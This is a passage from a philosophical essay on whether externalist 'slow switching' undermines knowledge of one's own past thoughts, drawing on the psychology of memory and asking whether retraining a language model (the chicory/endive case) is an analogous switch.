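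Boghossian might look for an intermediate sense of "forgetting" that includes losing a concept but not encountering fake barns. The argument would still fail, because Henry would still be a counterexample to M1, and M2 would be false of any thinker who had lost the old concept.

An old picture of memory as a storehouse may explain why M1 and M2 both sound obvious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* traces it from Plato, who compared the mind to a wax tablet, through Augustine, Locke and Hume. On this picture, forgetting is losing what was stored. Stored items may fade or become hard to reach, but they do not otherwise change. If that were right, someone who had lost nothing would still have everything they started with. On the displacement account, however, an item can stay in memory and come to be about something else.

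### Mary and President Nixon

Faria compares the memory argument with one that Mark Richard published in 1981 against temporalism, the view that some propositions are true at one time and false at another. A temporalist thinks "Nixon is president" expresses the same proposition whenever anyone says it, and that this proposition was true in 1970 and is false now. Eternalists think the complete proposition includes the time, so its truth value never changes.

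Suppose that Mary believed in 1970 that Nixon was president, and that she still believes everything she once believed. If what she believed was a proposition without a date, it seems to follow that she now believes that Nixon is president. But she could keep all her old beliefs without believing that Nixon is president now. The eternalist avoids this problem by including the date in the proposition, so that Mary still believes that Nixon was president in 1970.

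Both arguments include the premise that the thinker has kept everything, and a plausible view about content then makes it hard to say what has been kept. Temporalists answer Richard by denying that keeping a belief always means believing the same proposition. Gottlob Frege observed that if someone said something yesterday using the word "today", they have to use "yesterday" to say the same thing today. Mary similarly keeps her belief by putting it in the past tense.

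Richard raised another objection to temporalism. Early in 1964, Mary correctly believes that Lyndon Johnson will be re-elected. In 1966 she believes the same about the next election, but by 1968 she has given that belief up. The temporalist seems to count these as one belief, so Mary couldn't give up the second while keeping the first. Faria replies that tenses can refer to dates, so Mary can go on believing that in 1964 Johnson was going to be re-elected.

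At the bus stop Oscar also knows that it is raining. Ten years later, he has forgotten nothing, but he no longer knows that it is raining, only that it was. So M1 is false if it requires a person to know the same thing in the same words. The memory argument can survive this, because it concerns a fact about a particular date: what Oscar was thinking on 1 June 2000.

Faria thinks the answer to Richard makes Boghossian's problem more serious. Mary can adjust the tense of her belief only if the rest of it stays the same, and under externalism the rest may change. He concludes that neither problem has a solution, but still accepts temporalism and externalism, along with the losses they bring. On his view, people sometimes lose access to an old thought "through no forgetting", so Boghossian's platitude is false.

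His pessimism about Boghossian's problem depends on rejecting Burge's account of memory, which he finds too idealised. The two cases also differ, because Mary knows that years have passed and so knows to change the tense, while Oscar has no idea that his word "water" needs any adjustment. He is more like someone who sleeps through a whole day and, on waking, still calls the day before "today".

### Goldberg's argument without memory

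According to Kraay, Goldberg argued in 1997 that the memory argument contains a sound intuition, and he tried to restate it without the questionable assumptions about memory. Suppose the visitor tells Oscar that someone has been moving him back and forth between planets for decades, but doesn't say which planet he is on now. Oscar looks at his glass and says, "I am thinking that water is wet." He realises that this report has two possible readings, one about H2O and one about XYZ, and that he can't choose between them without investigating his surroundings. On Goldberg's principle about rival interpretations, he does not know what he is thinking. Objections to M1 and M2 do not apply to this argument, because it involves no earlier time and nothing that Oscar might have forgotten.

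Brueckner replied that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge, and an ordinary case supports him. A teacher who sees one of two identical twins raise his hand knows that the boy wants to speak, and knows what she is thinking about him, even if she cannot tell whether he is Tom or Tim. Oscar can single out the liquid in his glass in the same way without knowing its chemistry. But this works better for present thoughts than for remembered ones. When Oscar looks back from 2010 to the bus stop, there is no glass to point at, and only his memory can connect him with the liquid he was thinking about. Memory may therefore matter more to the dispute than Goldberg's version suggests.

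Goldberg's argument also does not apply to anyone who has not heard about the switches, including Oscar in the morning. Goldberg (2005) later set out to rebut Boghossian in *The Dialectical Context of Boghossian's Memory Argument*.

### How much of Boghossian's case is left?

Boghossian could repair M1 by adding conditions, so that S knows at t2 what S knew at t1 if S loses no stored information, keeps the concepts involved, and encounters nothing new that undermines the belief. This version is hard to deny, and neither Henry nor the lobotomy patient is a counterexample to it. But Boghossian then needs a thinker who meets all these conditions and is still ignorant at t2. Since the conditions exclude everything that could have gone wrong after t1, the cause of the ignorance must already have been present at t1. Boghossian would have to identify that cause, presumably by returning to his argument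 that a regularly switched thinker cannot rule out a twater thought, and that argument does not involve memory.

So M1 and M2 do not give Boghossian an independent way to reach his conclusion. But a critic who rejects them and shows that Oscar could have lost his knowledge of his own thought between 2000 and 2010 still has to show that he had it in 2000 and explain how that was possible. Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, makes a similar complaint about replies to Boghossian's argument from what a switched thinker can rule out. He says they block the argument without explaining under what conditions people know their own minds, which is what Boghossian had hoped to learn from it.

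## Does human memory preserve content or rebuild it?

Burge's preservative memory would explain how Oscar could still know in 2010 what he was thinking in 2000, but only if the content of his thought survived unchanged. Psychologists now generally think that people remember an event by building a new representation of it from stored traces, their present beliefs and whatever prompted the recall. By 2010 many of Oscar's beliefs about what he calls "water" are about twater, and he would use some of them to rebuild his memory of the earlier thought.

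### Ghosts and broken glass

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked English readers to remember "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story about a young man who joins a war party and learns that his companions are ghosts. They read the story twice, then wrote it out about fifteen minutes later and again after longer intervals, sometimes years. In his 1932 book *Remembering*, Bartlett reported that their versions became shorter and more like English stories. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and some readers left out the ghosts or explained them away.

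In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the others. Some of those 16 may have been guessing from the word "smashed" rather than remembering glass.

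The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* reports that most researchers now regard memory as normally constructive, though the case is clearest for memories of events in one's own past. Construction need not make memories less accurate, because witnesses to an event also work true information from others into their memories of it.

These experiments show that people misremember details, but they do not show that a memory can come to be about something else. A student who remembers broken glass still remembers the crash in the film, which is why we can say she is wrong about it. Bartlett's readers come a little closer to Oscar's case, because they replaced unfamiliar concepts with familiar ones. But they had the concept of a canoe all along, and could have noticed the change if someone had shown them the original story.

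### Sophie, Sam and the Vikings

Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, used the psychology of memory against Burge. They argue that people's interests and other beliefs affect their memories at every stage, from taking information in to retrieving it. The phrase "purely preservative", they say, instead suggests a Hall of Records that stores a photograph of each scene and later returns it unchanged.

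Christensen and Kornblith use two imaginary people to argue that this matters for justification. Sophie and Sam both believe that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both had good reasons for the belief but have forgotten them, and both would have lost the belief long ago if it had not fit with their other beliefs about the Vikings. Sophie got those other beliefs from an excellent course. Sam got his from a crackpot's book, which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb and found a polio vaccine but does not discuss who reached America first. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. If so, the beliefs that keep a memory in place affect its justification, and when those beliefs come from experience, part of the memory's justification does too.

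The judgment about Sam is open to doubt. People use silly sentences to remember the order of the planets, and their beliefs about that order are not unjustified as a result. Christensen and Kornblith could answer that a silly sentence only helps people recall the order, whereas Sam's beliefs about the Vikings support one another as reasons. But it is hard to see how a belief about light bulbs could be a reason to think that the Vikings got to America first.

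Even if they are right about Sam, Oscar is more like Sophie. He formed his beliefs about the liquid around him in the ordinary way, over ten years of drinking it. He falsely believes that it is the same liquid he drank as a child, but he has no reason to doubt this. The objection would make his knowledge of his thought at the bus stop partly empirical. That is awkward for Burge's wider view of reasoning, but it does not establish M3, which denies that Oscar has this knowledge at all.

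Christensen and Kornblith also describe Annie, who remembers Pythagoras's theorem but not how she learned it. She may have proved it, or she may have heard it from another student after considering whether he was lying. If her belief is not a priori even when she once proved it, then relying on memory stops knowledge from being a priori after all. If it is a priori just because she remembers it, then so is her belief that she lives in Hinesburg. Burge could say that the answer depends on how she learned the theorem, but then two people who now have the same beliefs, reasons and memories could differ in whether their justification is a priori. Christensen and Kornblith admit that philosophers who reject internalism may not mind this.

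In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, Burge (1997) replied that he does not use the distinction between preservative and substantive memory to mark the limits of the a priori. Substantive memory can also contribute to an a priori justification if the person remembers a past intellectual event, such as thinking Descartes's "I think". This helps Oscar, whose thought in the rain was such an event. Burge also allows that bad reasons someone can cite for a belief may sometimes override an entitlement they cannot cite. He could therefore agree that Sam's belief is unjustified without agreeing that Sam's memory failed to preserve anything.

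### A trace instead of a belief

Burge can also say that he is describing memory's role in reasoning, not how the brain stores information. Matthen's *Is Memory Preservation?* quotes a 2003 paper in which Burge says that anyone who draws an inference presupposes that they can reuse an earlier step with its warrant unchanged. Memory could fill this role by rebuilding the content of that step. In the same way, a composer can preserve a song by writing down the notes, even though someone has to turn them back into music.

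This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that rebuilding a thought automatically changes it. But a presupposition can be false. Someone who writes a cheque presupposes that the account has money in it, and the bank may still refuse to pay. The presupposition is also easier to defend for a proof than for Oscar's memory. Matthen accepts that the mind may literally keep an experience for a short time, long enough to finish a sentence and possibly to grasp a proof, but Oscar has to remember for ten years.

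Matthen thinks that memory keeps only a trace, from which the mind constructs a belief when it needs one. He once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef at a restaurant called Lumière. If a friend tells him that someone else now has the job, he forgets nothing, but he now believes that Feenie *used to be* the chef there. Something in him has stayed the same, but he has given up the old belief, so it can't be that. He concludes that the trace can produce either belief, depending on what else he believes. The original warrant does not survive intact either. He once had good reasons to believe that a pound was worth 2.2 Canadian dollars, but they are not good reasons to believe it today.

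Memory also rebuilds images. Sigmund Freud described a childhood memory of a meadow in which he could see himself playing with two cousins. He had never seen himself from across a meadow, so his memory cannot have been a stored copy of something he saw. Matthen adds that people can often switch a remembered scene between their own viewpoint and an onlooker's, which they cannot do with a scene in front of them.

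Matthen agrees with Burge that people can rely on what they remember without first arguing that their memory is reliable. He adds that they usually need other information to turn a trace into a belief, and he allows that this may be a small correction to Burge's view. The correction is small in the Feenie case because the extra information concerns the time and "chef" means the same throughout. It could matter more for Oscar, whose trace comes from a thought about water. If his present concept alone determines which liquid the rebuilt thought is about, that thought will be about twater. We can't tell from Matthen's argument whether the trace or the present concept determines this.

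### Memories that work like pronouns

Lawlor (2002), in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, agrees with Burge that memory preserves content, but thinks that defending this view against Christensen and Kornblith requires explaining how memory does so. She models the mechanism on anaphora, the relation between a pronoun and the earlier words that give it its reference, which she extends to thoughts.

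Suppose that on the afternoon of 1 June 2000 Oscar sees a woman leave her umbrella at the bus stop and thinks she has forgotten it. He is looking at her, so it is clear whom he is thinking about. That evening he thinks she must have got wet on the way home. He can no longer see her, but his thought is about her because it continues the earlier one. Ten years later he tells his wife that the woman had red hair. In fact her hair was brown, and Oscar has confused it with the red hair of a neighbour on Twin Earth. His statement is still about the woman at the bus stop, not his neighbour, so it is false.

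If Oscar's memory of his thought about water works like this, he can rebuild much of the scene and still be thinking about the right liquid. The link to the earlier thought determines what the memory is about, and errors in the details don't break it. Lawlor treats this dependence of one thought on another as a basic feature of how the mind is organised. She does not suppose that the mind literally contains pronouns. Some philosophers believe that people think in a "language of thought", made up of sentence-like symbols in the brain, and they might look for an inner symbol corresponding to "she".

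The comparison also suggests how preservation could fail. In "Ann waved to Beth as she was leaving", "she" could refer to either woman. Similarly, after ten years Oscar may have merged several memories of waiting for a bus in the rain, some from Earth and some from Twin Earth. His memory would then have no single earlier thought to take its content from.

### Does the recalled content have to be the same?

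Bernecker rejects the view that remembering produces a copy, which he calls the xerox model of memory. Besides a causal connection through memory traces, he requires only that the original content entail the recalled content. By this test, a reader who recalls boats where the story had canoes is still remembering the story, since a canoe is a boat. A reader who recalls fishing where the story had seal hunting is not remembering that part, because people can hunt seals without fishing. The students who recalled broken glass also fail the test, since a crash can happen without broken glass.

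Suppose Oscar has ended up with a merged concept of water and twater. If he once swam in water, it follows that he swam in water or twater, so under this looser standard his recollection of the swim can still be a memory. But people do not think everything that follows from what they think, so his having *thought* that water is wet does not imply that he thought that water or twater is wet. Bernecker's condition therefore allows for some loss of detail in memories of events, but a merged concept would still prevent Oscar from remembering his thought, which is what the memory argument is about.

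### Three problems about justification

Oscar might also remember the right content but no longer be justified in believing that he had the thought. Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, argues against the view that a belief that was justified when formed, and is kept in memory, stays justified unless the person acquires a reason to doubt it. He describes three cases to which he thinks defenders of this view have no good answer.

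Smith formed a justified belief some weeks ago and has since forgotten the evidence for it. At noon a mental twin of Smith comes into existence, with the same beliefs and apparent memories that are all misleading. If the twin's belief is unjustified, two people with identical minds differ in what they are justified in believing. If it is justified, this cannot be because memory preserved anything, since the twin has no past. Content externalists can partly avoid this problem, because on their view a being that has just come into existence and has never dealt with water or with people who talk about it does not share Oscar's beliefs about water, so Oscar has no such twin.

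Brown learned something from a textbook and has forgotten where she learned it. She then discovers that the book is mostly false. If she loses her justification, she loses it because of news that seems to her unrelated to her belief, while someone just like her who had read a different book would keep it. If she keeps her justification, she can reasonably hold on to a belief that she could not reasonably form now on the same evidence. Both answers look odd, but neither is a problem for Oscar in the morning, because nobody has discredited anything he relied on at the bus stop.

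Black tries to recall something he once learned, but can't. Frise compares him with two other people who have the same past, one of whom recalls it vividly and the other only dimly. The person with the dim memory seems to have less justification than the person with the vivid one. If failing to recall it doesn't reduce Black's justification, he is as well justified as the person with the vivid memory and better justified than the person with the dim one, which is hard to believe. If it does reduce his justification, Frise thinks the most promising explanation is that memory justifies a belief only if the person is disposed to recall it. But Earl Conee and Richard Feldman had already proposed that a disposition to recall something as known can itself justify a stored belief. If they are right, there is no need to say that memory preserves justification as well.

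Frise says only that their proposal is simpler, and does not endorse it. It would count Oscar as justified, since he answers his wife at once. But a disposition to recall something does not guarantee that the recalled content is the original one. In *The Justificatory Power of Memory Experience*, Teng raises a related difficulty for dogmatism, the influential view that seeming to remember something can by itself justify a belief. Teng compares some kinds of memory construction with cases where a person's beliefs or wishes affect what they see. Someone who sees a face as angry only because they expected it to be angry does not seem to have gained much evidence of anger. Similarly, if Oscar seems to remember a thought only because he would expect to have had it, the experience does little to justify his belief that he had it.

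### How much does Oscar keep?

Jay Richardson argues in *Slow switching and the psychology of memory* (*Mind & Language*) that everyone in the debate about the memory argument has overlooked the science of memory. Richardson develops parts of a theory of what episodic memories (memories of events in one's own past) represent, and uses it to defend externalism. In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Richardson suggests that this approach could replace purely a priori treatments of slow switching. The criticism of the debate is fair to Burge's exchange with Ludlow, but it seems less fair to Bernecker, who spent two years in the late 1990s reading psychological and philosophical work on memory.

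Science alone probably cannot settle whether Oscar's memory is about water, since Burge and Ludlow assign different contents to the same brain state. But psychologists can investigate how much of a recollection comes from an old memory trace and how much from present beliefs. The balance between the two affects whether Oscar knows what he was thinking.

If Oscar's answer to his wife comes mainly from a trace of the original thought, he can misremember details of the scene, such as which bus shelter he was in, and still be right about what he was thinking. But the trace might contain only the rain and the waiting, and he might fill in the thought by imagining what he would naturally think in such weather. He would then have given the same answer even if he had been thinking that buses are always late, so he does not know what he was thinking, even if his answer is right. The same thing could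 happen to the woman next to him who never left Earth, so this kind of ignorance does not depend on externalism.

Gibbons's account is more vulnerable to the evidence than Burge's. Gibbons needs Oscar to have kept the same belief for ten years, whereas Burge can accept that Oscar rebuilds a belief from a trace, as long as the rebuilt belief has the old content and warrant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frise argues that people have no stored beliefs if believing something means standing in a special relation to a mental representation of it, because human memory does not work in the way that storing such beliefs would require.

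Boghossian cannot use any of this evidence that people lose details or fill gaps with guesses to support M3, because he stipulates that his thinker forgets nothing. We can suppose that this thinker has kept a full trace of his thought in the rain and rebuilds the thought without adding anything false about the scene. Whether the rebuilt thought is about water then depends on whether the trace can still give it the concept he had on Earth.

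## Is retraining a language model a case of slow switching?

A slow switch changes what Oscar's thoughts are about without his noticing. Something similar can happen to a language model only if its words or internal states are about something and its links with the world help determine what. Philosophers disagree about both points. Apparently none of them has connected this dispute with the memory argument, so we have to use Oscar's case to work out how the argument applies to retraining.

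### Are a model's words about anything?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the words of a model trained only on text may refer to plants, even though the model has never seen or tasted one. In their example, Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel in fact proved. If Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, although what he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. His word gets its reference from the history of other people's use of it. Ants whose tracks in the sand happened to spell out the same sentence would have said nothing about anyone. A model learns from text that has the right kind of history, so its "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think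 current models are more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim their argument is decisive.

Saul Kripke's account of names, which Cappelen and Dever (2021) draw on in *Making AI Intelligible*, requires a speaker to intend to use a name as the person they learned it from used it. Cappelen and Dever think conditions like this are modelled too closely on human beings, and look for something in a program's training that could replace them. One of their proposals adapts Gareth Evans's idea that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. On this proposal, if most of the important information a system associates with "Peano" came from Peano, the name refers to him, even if some of the information is wrong.

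Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that causal history is enough. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and they hold that only a speaker's intentions settle which variety of English is in use. These intentions need not be conscious, but they require concepts. They argue that a model acquires no concepts, because its training teaches it only which pieces of text tend to follow which. People read meaning into its output, as they might into the ants' tracks. If this is right, a model's "chicory" never referred to any plant, so retraining cannot change which plant it refers to.

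Part of their case is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about an animal or about cricket. This is true only of the model's first step. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the model starts with a generic list for each piece of text and then refines it, layer by layer, according to the surrounding words. A model can therefore process a British "boot" differently from a Canadian one. That doesn't give it intentions, but it weakens the claim that nothing inside it could distinguish the two uses.

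Others think that what a model's words mean does not depend on links to the world. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply Robert Brandom's view that a word's meaning is its role in the inferences speakers accept, such as the inference from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit". They suggest that models pick up such inferences from patterns in text, and that this may count against externalism. Retraining could then change what a word means by changing what the model infers from it. But as Mandelkern and Linzen note, people on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences from "water". On this view, then, Oscar's move would not change what he means by the word, and a similar change in a model's training text would not change what the model means by it.

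Millière and Buckner leave the dispute open in their survey and say that much depends on what one already believes about how words get their meanings. They report that some recent externalists try to do without the intentions that Kripke required. Koch, for instance, argues that engineers design models to continue past patterns of use, and that this design plays the same role as a person's intention.

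Even if a model's words refer, it may not have thoughts. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything. Millière and Buckner report stronger evidence for internal states that carry information and guide a model's output than for beliefs, partly because a model's answers can vary with the wording of a question. The memory argument concerns a thinker's knowledge of their own thoughts, so it applies to a model only if the model can know what it thought or meant. We can suppose, for the sake of argument, that it can.

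### What changes in a switch and in retraining

The main difference between the two cases is that moving Oscar to Twin Earth changes his surroundings and leaves his brain alone, while retraining a model changes its weights and may leave the computer where it is. Oscar's brain does change over the next ten years, but only as it would have on Earth, since twater tastes like water and his new neighbours say what his old ones would have said. The new content of his thoughts must therefore come from his surroundings. When a retrained model starts to write differently about chicory, the obvious explanation is its new weights.

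Changing a model's weights may be enough to change what its output is about. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network that recognises photographs of Pacific black ducks. Engineers use a description of an eider's colouring, rather than pictures of eiders, to adjust the weights until the network picks out eiders. Cappelen and Dever ask whether its reports are now about eiders, and think that such questions may have no answer until people settle on a way of treating these systems. If the reports are now about eiders, adjusting the weights changed their content, whereas Oscar had to live among twater drinkers before the content of his thoughts changed.

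But retraining can also change a model's links to the world, meaning whatever connects its words to things. These include the text it learned from and perhaps the people who use it. Since weights and links can change separately, there are four cases. Suppose the model originally learned from American text and served American users.

| | Links to the world stay the same | Links to the world change |
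|---|---|---|
| **Weights stay the same** | The model goes on answering Americans. Nothing switches. | The company offers the same model only to British users. This is a slow switch if a model's current users determine what its words refer to, and otherwise it is not. |
| **Weights change** | The company retrains the model on more American text. The model changes its beliefs or improves its skills, but this is not a slow switch. | The company retrains the model on British text. This can be a slow switch, usually mixed with changes of belief. |

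The model with British users seems closest to Oscar, because nothing inside it has changed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a related case, a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If English\* texts had the same statistical patterns as English ones, a model trained on them would plausibly have the same weights and produce the same output as a model trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models do not respond to whether text is intelligible. An externalist could instead treat the two models as another Oscar and his double, identical inside but different in what their words refer to.

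However, those models learned from different communities, whereas the model that moves to Britain keeps its American training and learns nothing new there. Oscar spent ten years collecting memories of twater, but a model with fixed weights stays in the position he was in on his first morning, however long the British use it. Cappelen and Dever allow reference to shift while the information in a system stays the same, because they think the dominant source depends partly on what interpreters care about. This is hard to believe about text the model has already written, since an American's letter about chicory is still about the same plant when it arrives in Leeds.

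When the weights change and the links do not, the model is more like Burge's arthritis patient after his doctor has corrected him. It may give up a false belief about chicory or learn to write better recipes, and still be writing about the same plant. Cappelen and Dever describe a case where such changes could go wrong, a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might get better at finding cancer than the people who trained it, or it might drift until it tracks some medically uninteresting feature of the blood. In the second case its output may no longer be about cancer, but this would not be a slow switch, because the program's own adjustments would have caused the change.

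When both the weights and the links change, we need a way to separate their effects. Imagine that British writers wrote exactly the same sentences about their chicory as Americans write about theirs. A company could then retrain one copy of the model on the British text and another on the matching American text, and both copies would end up with the same weights. If "chicory" still referred to different plants in their output, the difference could come only from the links. The copy retrained on British text would have undergone a slow switch as pure as Oscar's, although its weights had changed. So a change in weights does not by itself rule out a slow switch. Real British and American texts, however, do not match like this.

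### The model that wrote "chicory is bitter"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the example of chicory and endive to Peter Ludlow. In British shops, chicory is usually a pale, tightly packed head and endive is a mass of curly leaves, while Americans tend to use the names the other way round. The encyclopedia says that the two greens look the same to an untrained eye, which overstates the similarity. A diner might not notice which one is under the dressing, but cookery writers describe them differently, and a model trained on their books will learn the difference.

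Suppose a company trains a model on American text, and the model writes "chicory is bitter", which is about the curly plant. The company then retrains it on British text, where "chicory" names a different plant, and a user shows it the sentence and asks what it meant. Both plants are bitter, so the truth of the sentence does not show which one it was about.

The word presumably doesn't change its reference with the first British recipe. In Evans's own example, which Cappelen and Dever retell, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers take him for Turnip. At first they are wrong about who he is, because "Turnip" still refers to the man who left. As they get to know the newcomer, he gradually becomes the main source of what they associate with the name, and eventually it refers to him.

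Suppose the model's original American text used "chicory" 10,000 times and the British text used for retraining contains it 30,000 times. If dominance depended only on the number of uses, the pale plant would become the dominant source a third of the way through the retraining. But Evans thought that some information counts for more than the rest. The British text might mention chicory mostly in lists of ingredients, so that nearly everything the model could say about growing the plant still came from American gardeners. There would probably be a long period in which the word did not definitely refer to either plant. Nobody knows how often retraining causes a complete shift in practice.

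Other theories would date the change differently. If a model's words refer to whatever its speech community refers to, the date depends on when the model joined the British community. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make what its words refer to highly indeterminate. Millière and Buckner describe Mollo and Millière's proposal that internal states come to represent things in the world when training selects them for helping to produce accurate answers, especially when people rate those answers. On that view, the change might come when the company's raters began to reward the model for being right about the pale plant.

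On the displacement account, "chicory" in the retrained model's answer refers to the pale plant. If the model replies, "I meant that chicory is bitter," the reply is false, like Oscar's answer to his wife. Evans's view of names favours displacement, since one source takes over from another. Gibbons's example of asking one Vinnie the time counts against displacement, but it relies on a memory of a particular occasion. Whether anything in the model's weights could connect its answer with the occasion when it wrote the sentence is a separate question.

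On the cohabitation account, the model has both uses of the word, and the surrounding text can determine which one applies. "Chicory" would refer to the British kind in a recipe with courgettes and to the American kind in a recipe with zucchini. This is probably the more realistic description of a model trained on text from the internet, which would have included both uses from the start. But the sentence the user asks about contains no such clue. If nothing else connects the model's answer with the earlier sentence, the word in its answer may refer to the pale plant only because the user spells "colour" with a "u".

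Because the two names are exchanged, the retrained model can still write about the curly plant by calling it "endive". So even if the British use of "chicory" has completely displaced the American one, the model can state the correct answer, that it meant what it now calls endive. Displacement therefore doesn't support M3 here as it did for Oscar, who could no longer think the correct answer. Someone who thinks the model doesn't know what it meant has to argue that it can't tell which plant it was writing about.

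The model may be able to work this out. British writers sometimes mention that Americans use the two names the other way round, and the company may have told the model about its original training. The model could then infer that it had probably meant the curly plant. Its answer would be correct and well supported, but the support would come from evidence about its own history, not from preservative memory.

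### Which subject has to remember?

M1 makes sense only if S is the same subject at t1 and t2. If Anna does not know on Friday what Ben was thinking on Monday, we can't conclude that Ben didn't know it at the time. Oscar is clearly the same person at the bus stop and when he talks to his wife ten years later, but it is less obvious what stays the same when a company retrains a model.

One candidate for S is the weights. Cappelen and Dever distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure from the physical things that implement it. Considered abstractly, the weights are a list of numbers, and changing the numbers makes a different list. Retraining would then replace S, and we could infer nothing about what the old model knew from the new model's ignorance.

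We could instead think of the weights as something physical that survives alteration, as a brain does. M1 could then apply, but unlike Oscar's brain, weights can be copied. Suppose the company keeps an untouched copy of the American model and retrains another. If the untouched copy can say what "chicory" meant in the old sentence and the retrained one cannot, it would be odd to conclude that the original model never knew what the word meant. The untouched copy seems to have at least as good a claim to be the original.

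Copying raises another problem for the view that the subject is its weights. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, criticises the view that only models trained on human feedback can refer to things. On that view, if the feedback left a model's weights unchanged, the model would refer to things but an identical copy that had received no feedback would not. Søgaard thinks this leads to absurd results, given how often people copy models. It should trouble externalists less, since they already accept that Oscar and his double can be internally alike but think different things. But they must also accept that the weights alone do not determine what a model thought, so a subject with thoughts about chicory must be the weights together with their history.

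Another candidate is a single running conversation. In it, the model writes "chicory is bitter" and could judge, as it writes, that this is what it is thinking. M1 then has a single subject, but a conversation normally uses the same weights from beginning to end. No retraining takes place between t1 and t2, so the switch that the memory argument requires does not occur. The exception is when a user returns to an old conversation after the company has replaced the weights. The new weights then continue a text that the old ones produced. This is like Oscar finding his diary on Twin Earth, except that here we can also ask whether the reader is the one who wrote it. How much the text preserves is a further question.

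The third candidate is the deployed system, the product people use under one name, including its current weights, instructions and stored records. It can survive retraining, much as a newspaper survives changes of staff, so it gives M1 a subject that exists at both t1 and t2. But a newspaper can know what it printed in 2000 even if nobody who works there remembers, because someone can look it up. For a subject like this, forgetting nothing might mean keeping the archive, and M1 would then be true only if the present staff could still understand the old articles correctly.

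The deployed system also takes part in thousands of conversations at once. It may be writing about the curly plant in one and the pale plant in another, calling both "chicory". A self-verifying judgment about either thought would occur only in the conversation containing that thought, since the judgment has to include the thought itself. Anyone using the memory argument against the system's self-knowledge would first have to explain why a judgment made in one conversation counts as something the whole system knew.

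## Do a model's weights preserve what it thought before retraining?

Even if the chicory model is the same thinker before and after the company trains it on British text, Burge's reply still requires something that preserves the earlier thought. In Oscar this is presumably a trace in his brain, and a model's nearest equivalent is its weights.

### What training leaves behind

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in some text. It works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made that token more probable, and nudges all the weights accordingly. The finished weights are a sum:

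W = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Here W₀ stands for the starting weights, and each Δ is the change from training on one batch of text. The final weights depend on every change, but nobody can work out a single change from the final weights alone.

The comparison exaggerates the loss, because models can recall many particular facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) treat a model's store of facts as an associative memory, in which a key retrieves a value. For someone's hometown, the key is the person's name together with the attribute "hometown", and the value is the city. The model uses the same weights for every key, so learning one fact also changes its internal response to similar keys. Later training can therefore disturb an old fact even if that fact doesn't appear in the new training data.

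Weights even hold some information about when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of questions about famous people in sequence, with random strings in place of the names. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last about 90 per cent of the time. After extra training on the task, the model itself could report the stage at which it had learned about a name with about 80 per cent accuracy, even for names left out of that extra training. But when the researchers trained the model on an early set again, its internal activity for that set became like its activity for recently learned sets. The model seems to have something like a sense of how recently it was trained on a fact, which is different from a memory of the occasion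 when it learned the fact.

### Systems that learn while people use them

A model computes its output from its weights and the context, and this does not normally change the weights. A sentence the model writes can affect them only if the company keeps the log and later trains the model on it.

Some companies retrain their models quickly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor updates its coding model from customers' use of it, as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of interactions into reward signals and adjusts the weights so that the model earns more reward. A customer's session affects the weights only as a small part of this signal, which makes the model more likely to produce the kind of edit that customers keep. A pianist similarly improves over hundreds of lessons, whether or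 not she remembers any of them.

Other systems change during the conversation. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that keeps training on the text it is given, which compresses that text into its weights. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026), the "fast" weights change with the current text while the "slow" ones stay fixed. Fast weights belong to a single sequence of text, so the model presumably cannot use them in a later conversation. *Delta N-gram* (2026) proposes a more lasting store, a separate memory table that the system writes to during use while the main network stays frozen. The Hope architecture in *Nested Learning* (2025) has parts that update at different rates. So a conversation leaves no trace in the weights of ordinary models, but this is not true of all models.

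### Does the chicory model meet Burge's conditions?

We can grant the first of the five conditions for preservative memory, that the American model really thought that chicory is bitter when it wrote the sentence.

The second condition is that having the thought caused a state that lasted until t2. An ordinary model fails this condition. Suppose one of two identical copies of the American model writes "chicory is bitter" while the other stays idle, and the company then retrains both on the same British text in exactly the same way. Their weights were the same before the retraining and are the same after it, so both copies will answer any question about the sentence in the same way. If the copy that wrote the sentence answers that it meant the curly plant, it cannot be giving that answer because it once had that thought.

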